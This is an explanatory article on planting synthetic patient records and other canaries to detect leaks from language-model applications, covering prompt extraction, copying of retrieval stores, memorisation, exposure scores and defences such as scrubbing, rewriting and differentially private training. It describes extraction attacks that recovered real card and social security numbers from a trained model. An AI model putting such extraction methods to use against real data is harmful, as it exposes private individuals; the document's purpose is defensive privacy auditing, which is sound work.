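# Synthetic personal records as leak detectors for language model applications

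## What is a synthetic personal record, and how can it reveal a leak?

A synthetic personal record is an entry about a person who does not exist, with a made-up name, number and address and usually one odd fact. Organisations and researchers plant such entries among real personal data, where nobody has an honest reason to use them. If the invented person's details later appear somewhere else, the real data around them has probably leaked too. An entry planted to detect leaks is called a decoy record. The technique is older than computers, but it has a new use in applications built on language models, because personal data can leave them by several routes that an ordinary database does not have.

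### One patient, three leaks

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions and helps the front desk. Someone at the clinic invents a patient named Maren Tolliver-Quist, born 14 March 1971, of 9 Sallow Court, with patient number 4471-90826 and an allergy to quince. The clinic then puts her record in three places.

The synthetic patient's entry goes into the system prompt as an example of how to lay out an appointment note. The system prompt contains the operator's hidden instructions, which the application places before the user's message. Patients are not supposed to see these instructions, but a user can sometimes get the model to reveal them, which is called prompt extraction. If the number 4471-90826 appears in an answer and the clinic has put it nowhere else the chatbot can reach, prompt extraction is the likely explanation.

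A copy of Maren's entry, with a different patient number, goes into the retrieval store, the documents the application searches for text to give the model. When a user asks about a blood test, the application finds the passages that match best and adds them to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from as it writes. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A user who wants to copy the store can ask many questions and save the answers. No real patient's care requires Maren's entry, so its appearance in an answer, or in a file for sale, suggests copying.

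Finally, the clinic fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further, in this case on the clinic's patient records. Maren is in that training data, under a third number. Months later, a user types her name and the model continues with that number, although it isn't in the system prompt and the application has fetched nothing. The number is stored in the model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. Retaining details specific to individual training examples in this way is called memorisation.

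Two more parts of the application, the output monitor and the logs, affect whether anyone notices a leak. An output monitor checks each answer before the user receives it. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks and controls from members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, gives the example of a bank's chatbot that is about to print a customer's full account number when a filter recognises the pattern and masks the number. The same filter could look for Maren's number. Logs store a history of what happened, and FINOS recommends that they cover users' inputs, the application's queries to its data sources, and the model's outputs.

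Without the logs, a clinic can miss many needless retrievals of patient data. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five language models access to 100 synthetic patients whose names, numbers and addresses served as canaries. A canary is any item, personal or not, planted to test whether it reappears or is memorised. The models could call a tool that returned these identifiers, and some of them called it for clinical questions that did not require it. In three of the models, under the study's strictest privacy policy, between 48 and 93 per cent of those needless calls left no canary in the final answer, so an output monitor would not have flagged them.

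### Searching for a string, or testing the model

When Maren's synthetic record leaks through the prompt or the store, a text search can detect it. The clinic keeps a list of what it planted and where, and chooses a marker from each entry, which is the exact string that a monitor searches for. Maren's number is a better marker than her name because a model may shorten the name, and a real person may have the same one.

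Lee and colleagues kept a registry of every planted value and scanned the models' stored answers for exact matches. In one check on 22,000 answers, they also ran a looser rule that accepted chosen fragments of the values, and both rules flagged the same 10,383 answers. Neither rule can catch a paraphrase. An answer that mentions "a woman in Sallow Court who can't eat quince" identifies Maren without containing her number, so Lee and colleagues treat their count of leaks as a lower bound.

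Memorisation is harder to catch by searching, because a model may retain Maren's number for years without printing it in any output that someone checks. But if the clinic can read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations, it can test directly whether the planted value is more probable than it should be.

Testing whether a model favours a value more than it should requires a baseline, which is easier to set for a planted value than for real data. Much of a real medical record is guessable. A patient on insulin probably has diabetes, so a model that fills in the diagnosis may be relying on general medical knowledge rather than anything it learned about that patient. A planted value drawn at random has no such connection to the rest of the record, so if a model systematically favours the right random values, it must have picked them up in training.

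Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, reduced this idea to its smallest form. They invented no person. They took patient histories from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, and attached to each history one of two labels, A or B, shuffled at random so that half the patients had each. After training, they gave the model a history and read off its raw scores for the two labels. The probability it gave to the true label, compared with the other one, is

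π = σ(z_true − z_other),

where z_true and z_other are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Their memorisation score is μ = 2π − 1. It is 0 when the model has no preference, close to 1 when it strongly favours the right label and close to −1 when it strongly favours the wrong one.

The average score was 0.969 for the 1,000 patients in the training data and −0.002 for 28,560 patients who were not in it. The model was often highly confident about the unseen patients too, but it was wrong about as often as it was right, so their scores averaged close to zero. A high probability for one planted value is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Better evidence comes from the pattern over many canaries, or from a comparison with values that nobody planted.

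Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted their model. They intended the design for about 230,000 patients but trained the model on only 1,000, until it had largely memorised their records. The experiment therefore shows that the test works when memorisation is almost certain, but its sensitivity on a normally trained model is still unknown.

The experiment closest to Maren's case is in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* by Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026). They planted 100 whole fabricated patients among 5,000 other synthetic records and gave each fabricated patient a medicine with a newly coined name, such as "Mabsartinib". After fine-tuning two models on the collection, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. They measured it on the medicine's name alone, first after the opening of the patient's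 record and then after a plain question about what the patient had been prescribed. Since each coined name occurs only in copies of one patient's record, low perplexity suggests memorisation. Exposure, another score of this kind, ranks a planted value among all the values that could have been planted.

A string match shows that one answer, on one date, contained the marker, whereas a statistical result describes the model, which may retain a value that no user ever extracts. Stibbe and colleagues note that recovering their labels does not by itself show that anyone could extract the clinical history.

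### Mailing lists, honeytokens and bank guidance

Firms that rent out postal mailing lists include decoy addresses that route mail back to the list's owner. According to ClickZ's *Direct Email Discipline*, the contract allows one letter to the decoy address, so a second shows that the customer broke it. Similarly, publishers of maps and directories have included fictitious towns, streets and people. One telephone company in Kansas put fictitious subscribers in its white pages, and four of them appeared in a rival's 1983 directory.

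Computer security has had its own word for this since February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros proposed "honeytokens" on a mailing list about intrusion detection. Defenders already used honeypots, which are decoy computers set out for intruders to attack, and he suggested that accounts and documents could do the same job. Lance Spitzner (2003) welcomed the idea in his reply and added that such items should carry "specific, obvious signatures" so that a detector could find them. That July, Symantec (2003) carried an essay in which Spitzner described a honeytoken as a digital resource with no authorised use, so that any use of it probably signals an intrusion or a breach of the rules. His classic example is a decoy hospital record for a bogus patient called John F. Kennedy, whom only a prying employee would look up. He also suggested hiding an invented credit card number in a database and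 having a network monitor search the traffic for those exact digits, which is the simplest form of the marker search.

Kennedy, though, is bait with a name chosen to stand out, while Maren has to pass unnoticed among real patients. Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, quantified the benefit of decoys that pass unnoticed. Because an intruder may be able to tell fake user accounts from real ones, they proposed storing every user's real password in a list with, say, 19 false ones, while a separate server keeps the position of the real one. An intruder who steals the list and cracks all 20 entries still has to choose which one to use. If nothing distinguishes the false passwords, the intruder has a 1 in 20 chance of picking correctly and a 19 in 20 chance of setting off the alarm.

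The security company Thinkst offers a free honeytoken service called Canarytokens, with dozens of types, including Word files, cloud keys and web links. Most of them send a signal when someone opens or uses them. Zeltser writes in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* that the alerts remain informative because nothing legitimate should trigger them. A name and a patient number in plain text cannot send a signal, so somebody has to watch the place where they surface. Contact details are a partial exception, because one type of Canarytoken is a unique email address. A decoy patient record could include one, as in the mailing-list trick.

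FINOS added canaries to its guidance for language model applications. *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) announced the first version of its framework in June 2025, which covered 34 risks and mitigations. An early text of the relevant control, FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, uses the phrase "data leakage canaries" and lists model responses, external logs and internet forums as places where one might appear. Version 3, dated 26 October 2026, still includes the control.

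FINOS's *AI Data Leakage Prevention and Detection* advises firms to embed canaries in the data streams, prompts and queries they send to models. These may be unique strings or "fictitious identifiers"; the identifiers are close to decoy records. The firm then monitors code repositories, forums, paste sites, the dark web and its internal systems. If a canary appears, the security team should be alerted immediately. The team looks for the likely source, works out how much data has leaked, and contains the damage, for instance by isolating the service, notifying the outside provider or revoking credentials.

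The FINOS advice is sensible but has two gaps. It recommends canaries for session data, the material that passes between users and a model, mainly with outside providers in mind. For the extraction of training data, it recommends monitoring the filters around the model and does not mention canaries, although researchers have built the statistical tests for that kind of leak. The control also gives no figures for how often canaries detect a leak or raise a false alarm.

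### Why invent a whole person?

A synthetic personal record like Maren's is useful because it is exposed to the same hazards as the data it is meant to protect, although a random string would be easier to use. Thirty-two random characters will in practice never occur anywhere by accident, and a monitor can find them instantly.

An application with a retrieval store returns passages that resemble the user's question. Someone who extracts patient records by asking about allergies may well receive Maren's. A string of random characters is unlikely to be returned because it resembles no question.

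Synthetic records can also show what a privacy filter misses. Before fine-tuning on their records, Zhao and colleagues ran them through a scrubber, a program that replaces names, telephone numbers, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders. The scrubber left the invented medicine names in place, and models trained on the scrubbed records generally leaked them about as readily as models trained on the originals. Because the synthetic records had the same form as real patients' records, they showed what the scrubber would leave in a real one. If the planted secret had been the patient's name, the scrubber would have deleted it and the record could not have revealed a leak, so it helps to plant an unusual fact instead.

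A thief may also look for decoys and avoid them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which concerns planted passwords and keys, lists the features that can give away a canary made from a template: its prefix, length, checksum, or entropy (roughly, how random its characters look). It also gives a formula for the chance that a thief who cannot tell canaries from real items takes a canary. If k canaries sit among m real items and the thief takes one at random, the chance is k/(m + k), before any allowance for alarms that fail. Juels and Rivest's 19 in 20 is this fraction with 19 decoys and one real password. Ten decoy patients among 990 real ones give only 1 in 100, though a thief who copies the whole store takes all ten. If the thief can recognise the real items, the chance can fall sharply, however many canaries the defender has planted.

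Realistic surroundings should help, and Zeltser advises placing bait among plausible neighbours, but there is little evidence from measurements. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, compared 32 template-made credentials with 32 that carried an organisation's own domain and service names. The two sets were about equally well formed, but the tailored credentials scored 0.705 for fitting their context, against 0.396 for the template-made ones. A rule-based program assigned those scores, partly giving credit for the same names that Weinberg's generator inserts. The "human acceptance" figure also came from a formula, without human judges. None of this work tested whether a thief can pick an invented patient out of a file of real ones.

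The defender gives up uniqueness, because real people share names, birthdays and streets, and a number in a valid format may belong to someone. Lee and colleagues state that they could not guarantee their planted values were unissued, and their invented social security numbers fell in a range that the authorities can assign. This did no harm in their experiment, where a planted value could reach an answer only through the one tool. But a clinic that searches the open web for its decoys may find a real person with the same name. The clinic can choose values that nobody can hold, as Lee and colleagues did by putting their invented email addresses under a domain reserved as invalid. However, a thief can learn which values are reserved, so each field that uses one makes the record easier to recognise as a fake.

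## How can you measure whether a model has memorised a planted record?

If a clinic has fine-tuned a model on records that include Maren's, it can compare the probability the model gives her patient number with the probabilities it gives other numbers she might have had. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) turned this comparison into a standard test, and researchers still report its score, called exposure. The researchers planted random digits and words without attaching them to invented people, but the same calculation works for Maren's patient number, which has nine digits like the number in their main example.

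### Planting a number and ranking it

The tester begins with a template, a fixed text with a gap in it. Carlini and colleagues used "The random number is" followed by nine blanks. For Maren, the template would be her record with the patient number left out.

The tester then defines R, the set of all values that could fill the gap, and draws one at random, with every value equally likely. Nine free digits give a billion values, but if every number at the clinic starts with 4471, only five digits are free and R has 100,000 members. R therefore has to match how the clinic actually drew the number.

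Next, the tester inserts the completed text into the training data a chosen number of times (more copies generally mean more memorisation) and trains the model. Every training setting should match the real run, because the optimiser, batch size or training time can change how much the model memorises.

After training, the tester puts each value in R into the template and computes its log-perplexity:

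log-perplexity = −log₂ P(text)

P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, calculated by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive piece. A text with one more bit of log-perplexity is half as probable. The tester sorts the values from lowest to highest log-perplexity, and the planted value's position in that list is its rank.

Raw log-perplexity is a poor measure of memorisation. As Carlini and colleagues point out, any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Ranking values within one template removes most of this difference in baseline probability, and choosing the planted value at random keeps the rest from systematically favouring it.

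Exposure puts the rank on a logarithmic scale:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Here |R| is the number of values in R. For a nine-digit number, log₂|R| is about 29.9, so a planted number at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits. Exposure falls to 19.9 bits at rank 1,000, 1 bit halfway down the list, and 0 bits in last place.

The exposure formula compares how many guesses it takes to find the planted number with and without the model. Someone who knows only the template needs about half a billion guesses on average. Someone who can query the model can try the numbers it rates most probable first, and needs as many guesses as the planted number's rank in that order. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the first count divided by the second, plus one so that it is never negative. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed with the model.

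In a worked example, Carlini and colleagues trained a small network on five megabytes of financial news with the number 281265017 inserted. The number's log-perplexity was 14.63, the lowest of the billion candidates. The next lowest, 281265117, differs by one digit and scored 18.56, so the planted number was about 15 times as probable as that one. The next few candidates also differed only slightly from the planted number.

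### How often would an unseen number score as high?

If a filter had deleted Maren's record before training, the trained model would still rank the billion numbers, and it might put those with repeated digits or leading zeros near the top. But the clinic drew her number at random and nothing about that draw reached the model, so her number would be equally likely to have any rank.

To reach an exposure of at least e bits, the number needs a rank no higher than |R|/2ᵉ. At most a fraction 2⁻ᵉ of the ranks satisfy this. Therefore

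P(exposure ≥ e, if the model never saw the number) ≤ 2⁻ᵉ

Ten bits of exposure would occur by chance about once in 1,024 tests, and twenty bits about once in a million. Ties can only lower the exposure, because the rank counts every value that scores at least as well as the planted one.

This guarantee comes entirely from the random draw. If a clinic employee instead picks a number because it looks realistic, the model may rank it highly for the same reason. The same problem applies to coined words, such as the medicine names that Zhao and colleagues gave their fabricated patients. To get a valid rank for a coined name, a tester would have to coin a long list of names in the same way, pick one at random to plant, and keep the others for comparison.

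The guarantee also covers only one canary, chosen in advance. If the clinic plants 100 independent canaries and reports the highest exposure, the chance that at least one passes ten bits by luck is about 9 per cent.

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculated the exposure that unmemorised canaries get by chance. The median is 1 bit, but the mean is about 1.44 bits because the logarithm spreads out the scores of the top-ranked canaries. A quarter of unmemorised canaries reach 2 bits. A mean exposure of 1.5 bits is therefore almost no evidence of memorisation, though a reader who assumes that unmemorised canaries score zero could easily mistake it for evidence. Jagielski prefers the median, which a few extreme canaries barely affect.

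The median exposure can also be expressed as a detection rate. A test that treats any value scoring better than the median canary as memorised will detect half the canaries. If the median exposure is 10 bits, the test will also wrongly flag about one in a thousand unplanted values, which is its false positive rate.

Jagielski used the same two rates to test claims of differential privacy, the mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change a model. A parameter called ε sets the limit, with smaller values giving more protection. The canaries show that

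ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

so a median of 10 bits rules out any ε below about 6.2. That figure still needs a correction for sampling error, and if the tester planted several copies of each canary, the bound has to be divided by the number of copies.

### Comparing with a sample

Scoring a billion candidates is slow, and longer secrets are out of reach. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a search through every 16-digit card number would occupy one ordinary graphics processor for 4,100 years. Testers therefore usually compare the planted value with m unplanted values drawn at random from R. If b of those score at least as well as the planted one, then

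p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the model never saw the planted value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why both ones belong in the formula. Without memorisation, the planted value and the m others are draws of the same kind, so each is equally likely to come first. The planted value would therefore beat all the others by luck in one of every m + 1 tests on average, so the p-value cannot be below 1/(m + 1).

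Calculating the p-value as b/m is a mistake because it gives exactly zero when the planted value comes first. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics. If researchers test 30,000 genes against 1,000 random comparisons each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even when no gene has any effect, and no later correction for multiple tests can remove them.

Small comparison sets are common in recent work. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) planted network identifiers, such as IP addresses, and ranked each against only 100 variants. The variants shared the planted value's format and a fixed part of it, such as its beginning or ending. This is a good precaution because a model could learn the format and the fixed part from the rest of the data. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*,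 planted invented names with four-digit codes and ranked each code against all the others. They also taught models that read screenshots to type a longer code, and compared that code with 19,999 random alternatives out of about nine trillion possible ones.

| Planted value | Unplanted values compared | Highest possible exposure | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network identifier | 100 | 6.7 bits | 1 in 101 |
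| Four-digit code | 9,999 | 13.3 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| Long code in a screenshot | 19,999 | 14.3 bits | 1 in 20,000 |
| Nine-digit number | 999,999,999 | 29.9 bits | 1 in a billion |

An exposure of 6.7 is thus a perfect score in one study and a middling one in another, so a paper that reports exposure also needs to report the size of the comparison set. *TRAP* (2026) ranks real personal values against at most 63 others of the same type from the same collection of text, which caps exposure at 6 bits. The 2⁻ᵉ guarantee doesn't apply to these ranks because the real values weren't drawn at random, but the ranks are still useful for comparing models.

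Exposure can be estimated above the ceiling of log₂|R|, but the result then depends on a fitted curve. Carlini and colleagues scored a sample of unplanted values, fitted a skewed bell curve to their log-perplexities, and calculated how far into the tail the planted value lay. This is why some of their nine-digit canaries have exposures of 35 or more. The estimate helps to distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead.

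The curve matched the data well in a test on a million samples. But the part that matters is the far tail, which contains too few samples to check the fit well. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to a related test that fits a bell curve, because a false positive rate taken from a fitted tail is only as good as the fit. A tester who needs a smaller p-value should score more unplanted values rather than rely on the fitted tail.

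### Google's email model and the Enron secrets

The largest experiment in *The Secret Sharer* tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users, and a suggestion based on one person's message could appear on someone else's screen. Carlini and colleagues planted phrases of five or seven random words. The first two and last two words were the template, and the one or three words in the middle were the secret. They inserted different phrases between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the full model on more than a billion sequences.

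Phrases that occurred only once or a few times showed no sign of memorisation. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10 bits, so the model had learned something about the phrase but was still far from suggesting it. If the secret is three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, a model with ten bits of exposure would still rank nearly eight billion other phrases as more likely. The team used these results to decide how much the model could learn from any small group of users. *The Secret Sharer* also describes exposure-based regression tests for Smart Compose, which could warn engineers if a later version memorised more.

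Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program to test whether high exposure means that someone could recover a secret. It builds the secret one character at a time, always extending the most probable partial string. For a well-memorised nine-digit number, it needed about 100,000 queries, where trying every number would have taken a billion. Over many models with nine-digit canaries, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31, so the secret practically had to rank first among all possible numbers.

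Carlini and colleagues then looked for secrets that nobody had planted. The Enron emails, which a US regulator published after the company's collapse, contain real social security and credit card numbers. The researchers trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had sent at least one such number, and measured the exposure of ten of these numbers. Their search recovered three within hours: a social security number with an exposure of 32 and two card numbers with exposures of 48 and 52. It failed to recover another card number with an exposure of 36. That is higher than the social security number's 32, but the maximum for a 16-digit number is about 53 bits, so more than 100,000 candidates still ranked ahead of it.

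Real card numbers share opening digits and follow a checksum rule, so their format may explain some of their exposure. The three recovered numbers are much stronger evidence of memorisation.

A well-trained model can still memorise planted records. In one experiment, exposure peaked at the point in training when the model did best on unseen text. Stibbe and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately overfitted theirs.

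Exposure can also measure whether a defence works. Carlini and colleagues trained seven models with a differentially private method. Their exposures ranged from 1.1 to 3.6 bits, compared with 31 for the best ordinary model. By the rule above, a number absent from the training data would reach 3.6 bits about one time in twelve, so even the highest of the seven is weak evidence of memorisation. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), the metric has since influenced audits of production systems and helped spread TensorFlow Privacy, a software library for private training.

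### A memorised number may never appear in an answer

The planted number, 281265017, ranked first among a billion candidates, but the model would not have produced it from the prompt "The random number is" under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next piece of text. The most probable first digit after that prompt was 0, not 2. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete number because it fixes each digit without accounting for the ones that follow. Someone who already knew the first few digits could have obtained the rest.

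Schwarzschild and colleagues report both exposure and exact recovery by greedy decoding. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) also pairs exposure with a separate extraction test.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can print a number it has not memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on customers' questions to a bank, and planted records of 64 invented customers, each with a name and a four-digit reference. The target answer always contained the reference. In one version of the training data, the customer's message also contained the reference, while in the other, a placeholder replaced it in the message.

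With the placeholder, the model could produce the reference only by linking it to the rest of the message, and the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 copies. When the message contained the reference, the median stayed below 1.2 bits after 64 copies. This second model would still have appeared to leak in a careless test, because it repeated whatever reference a message contained, including new ones the researchers had substituted, so a test for Maren's number has to keep the number out of the prompt.

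The rest of the prompt also affects measured exposure. Carlini and colleagues found higher exposure when they scored a number with the text on both sides of it than when they scored the digits alone (7.5 bits against 6.1 in one comparison). A clinic that wants the most sensitive test should score Maren's number inside her full record. To learn what an ordinary user might obtain, it should use the kind of question a user would type.

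A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries. In the bank experiment, the median exposure was 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times. When the researchers mixed in canaries with other numbers of copies, including higher ones, the median for those with four copies rose to the 13.3-bit ceiling. It is therefore risky to treat one canary's exposure as that of the real records around it, because the canaries may have raised each other's scores and a real record may be easier or harder to memorise than any of them.

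Every calculation so far needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text the tester chooses. A clinic that trains its own model has access to these, but many commercial interfaces return only the finished answer. This rules out the rank test in its simple form and makes it much harder to test another party's model.

### From probability to extraction

A tester who sees only the model's answers can still ask the same question many times and look for the planted number. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, by Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, notes that the usual extraction test gives a yes or no for a single greedy query. A system that picks its words partly at random may give a different answer next time, so the paper proposes measuring the probability of extraction.

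If each attempt produces the secret with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a small probability p of producing the record, a 95 per cent chance of extracting it takes about 3/p attempts. The planted number 281265017 had a log-perplexity of 14.63, so its probability after the template's opening words was at least about 1 in 25,000. A 95 per cent chance of extracting it would therefore take at most about 76,000 attempts. Greedy decoding would have missed this memorised number, but an attacker could still have extracted it by sampling repeatedly.

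Cooper and colleagues define a text as memorised if the model gives it a higher probability than general predictability can explain. They call the text extractably memorised if, in addition, some fixed procedure will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

They tested the distinction on real text instead of planted records. For each of several books in the training data of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, they chose a later book by the same author as a baseline. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the baseline was a novel he published in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They removed quotations of older text from the newer novel and found that its most probable remaining passage of 50 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) had a probability of about 10⁻²¹. They took this as the limit of what a model could produce without memorisation.

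By this standard, the largest model tested on the books had memorised passages covering 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage that only just met the standard would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

Extraction without a baseline can instead overstate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues gave another open model, OLMo 2, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries too recent to be in it. With greedy decoding, the model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones. This means many short matches were good predictions rather than memorised text. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04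 per cent, and the single match among the newer passages was older text that the entry had reused.

When the planted value is random, the other values that the clinic could have drawn for Maren serve as the baseline. Length still matters, because a model can produce a short value by chance. A model that printed nine-digit numbers uniformly at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing hers within 100,000 attempts. If her value were a four-digit code and the model printed random four-digit codes, it would almost certainly produce hers in that many attempts, so a match would not be evidence of memorisation.

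Failing to extract a number is even weaker evidence, because random sampling isn't the only way to get text out of a model. Cooper and colleagues also ran a search that follows many probable continuations at once and takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts. It recovered passages covering 10.4 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including some that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed. Like the search in *The Secret Sharer*, this one needs the model's probabilities.

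## Which records leak from a trained model, and after how many copies?

A model can leak a record that appeared only once in its training data, but models differ greatly in how many copies it takes. Zhao and colleagues planted fabricated patients with invented medicine names in a set of records, then fine-tuned two open models on it. They gave each model a patient's record up to the point where the invented name should appear. When the record had appeared once in the training data, one model had on average a 16 per cent chance of producing the name, and the other about 1 in 37,000. With 64 copies, the chances were 99 and 69 per cent.

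### A hundred invented patients

The 5,000 background records came from Synthea, a program that generates realistic patient histories. To make a canary, Zhao and colleagues took the address, diagnoses and medicines from one of these records, assigned them to an invented person, and added a made-up medicine to the list. They divided the 100 canaries into five groups of 20 and inserted each canary into the training data 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group. The resulting 2,340 canary records made up nearly a third of the training data, a share a clinic could hardly accept in a model it meant to use. Training went through the data twice, so even a canary inserted once was used twice.

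Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion parameters, or weights, leaked more readily than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion. Size probably doesn't explain the gap, since larger models usually memorise more. The two also come from different families, and the researchers trained gpt-oss on the records in a chat format and Qwen on plain text. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

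The chances above come from the verbatim probe, which assumes an attacker who already has nearly all of the record. The question-based probe supplies only the patient's name and the medicine's first letter. Overall, scores on the two probes had a correlation of about 0.85 for each model. But at perplexities below 100, where the verbatim probe showed the most leakage, the correlation fell to 0.39 for Qwen and 0.05 for gpt-oss. Once a model can complete a record, its verbatim score is a poor predictor of whether it will answer a question about the patient.

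The figure for each number of copies is an average over 20 canaries, so 16 per cent could mean that three patients leaked almost every time and the rest hardly at all. Each group also contained different patients with different medicines, and some coined names are harder to predict than others. Zhao and colleagues note that the 32-copy group was harder even for a model with no fine-tuning. They therefore compare each group's score with that model's score on the same group, and the results do not show a clear relationship between leakage and number of copies.

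### Why removing names barely helped

Zhao and colleagues also tried several defences and compared them by ranking each planted medicine against 6,300 unplanted names from the same pool. The highest possible exposure in this test is 12.62 bits, and chance alone would give about 1.44 bits.

| Training method | Mean exposure, Qwen | Mean exposure, gpt-oss | Planted name ranked first, Qwen | Planted name ranked first, gpt-oss |
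|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 10.98 | 86% | 73% |
| Identifier scrubbing | 12.16 | 10.76 | 87% | 68% |
| Masking some tokens (Goldfish) | 10.38 | 8.90 | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5% | 1% |
| Differentially private training (ε = 8) | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0% | 0% |

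Scrubbing made almost no difference, because the scrubber in this experiment, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, looks for conventional identifiers, and a coined medicine isn't one. In one example it replaced a patient's name, address and social security number with placeholders but left her age, date of birth, and all her diagnoses and medicines. The model could learn the coined medicine without the name, because the verbatim probe prompts the model for the next item in a list of medicines, and that list went into training unchanged. After scrubbing, Qwen's chance of producing the medicine ranged from 7 per cent at one copy to 94 per cent at 64 copies.

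Scrubbing helps by cutting the direct link between the medicine and the name, but someone may still be able to identify the patient from a rare medicine alongside a birth date and thirty diagnoses.

Goldfish, a training method that leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training objective, did a little better. It leaves out the same tokens in every identical copy of a record, so extra copies never train the model to predict them. Qwen's chance of producing the medicine levelled off at 30 to 40 per cent, regardless of the number of copies.

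### Noise and rewriting

Differentially private training (DP-SGD) worked best. It calculates how each training example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total for the batch. With ε = 8, the chance of producing the medicine stayed below 1 in 100 billion at every number of copies, the same as for a model not trained on the records. With 100 canaries, the mean exposure varies by about 0.14 bits by chance, so Qwen's 1.74 is at most weak evidence of memorisation.

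The noise gave patients with repeated records more protection than the mathematics guarantees. The guarantee is for one training example, and ε grows in proportion to the number of identical copies. An ε of 8 for one example becomes 8 × 64 = 512 for 64 copies, which guarantees practically no protection. A clinic therefore could not have known from the guarantee that these patients would be protected. The noise also made the model noticeably worse at predicting new medical records.

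Rewriting, in which another language model rewrites every copy of every record before fine-tuning, had smaller downsides. In plain rewriting, that model is told to keep all the medical facts, so the coined medicine usually survives, but exposure on Qwen still fell from 12.22 to 6.86. Some of that fall may come from the test itself, because the exposure probe starts from the record's original wording. A model trained on rewrites wasn't trained on that wording, so it may still hold the fact in a form the probe doesn't detect.

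Privacy-aware rewriting goes further and replaces any detail rare enough to identify the patient with a plausible substitute. This brought the chance of a leak down to the level of the untrained model for the typical canary, but a few remained more likely to leak. On Qwen, 5 of the 100 planted names still ranked first out of 6,301, and the mean exposure of the other 95 works out at about 1.7 bits. Among the patients with 16 copies, one medicine had a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing, and the next most likely had a chance of about 1 in 100 billion.

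Repetition makes such failures more likely, because the rewriter handles each copy separately and has to catch the medicine every time. If it missed a rare detail in 2 per cent of copies, there would be about a 73 per cent chance that at least one of 64 copies kept it. The rewriter's ability also matters. When the small Qwen model replaced GPT-5.5 as the privacy-aware rewriter, 24 per cent of the planted names still ranked first.

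A clinic that uses this method should check whether Maren's quince allergy is still in the text after rewriting. If the rewriter removed it, the fine-tuned model cannot leak it, and a clean test result doesn't show whether the model leaks the details that the rewriter treated as ordinary and left in.

### Biographies in a pretraining corpus

Fine-tuning sets are small, so a few dozen copies of a record make up a noticeable share of one. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses billions of words. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch to see what happens to personal data during pretraining. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with planted passages.

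The planted personal data took three forms. Fabricated biographies were the closest to decoy records, and were built from a template with nine attributes, including name, nationality, birthday, email address and a random identifier. The other two were judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which contain details of real people, and invented chats under random usernames. Each text was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, which avoids much of the problem of unequal groups in the medical experiment. All the planted text, including book passages and exam questions for other tests, made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus of 100 billion tokens.

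After training on sixteen copies of a biography, the larger model (8 billion parameters) almost always supplied a missing detail when the prompt contained most of the text. Some of these tests offered a list of candidate answers, which made them easier. Accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt gave only the person's name.

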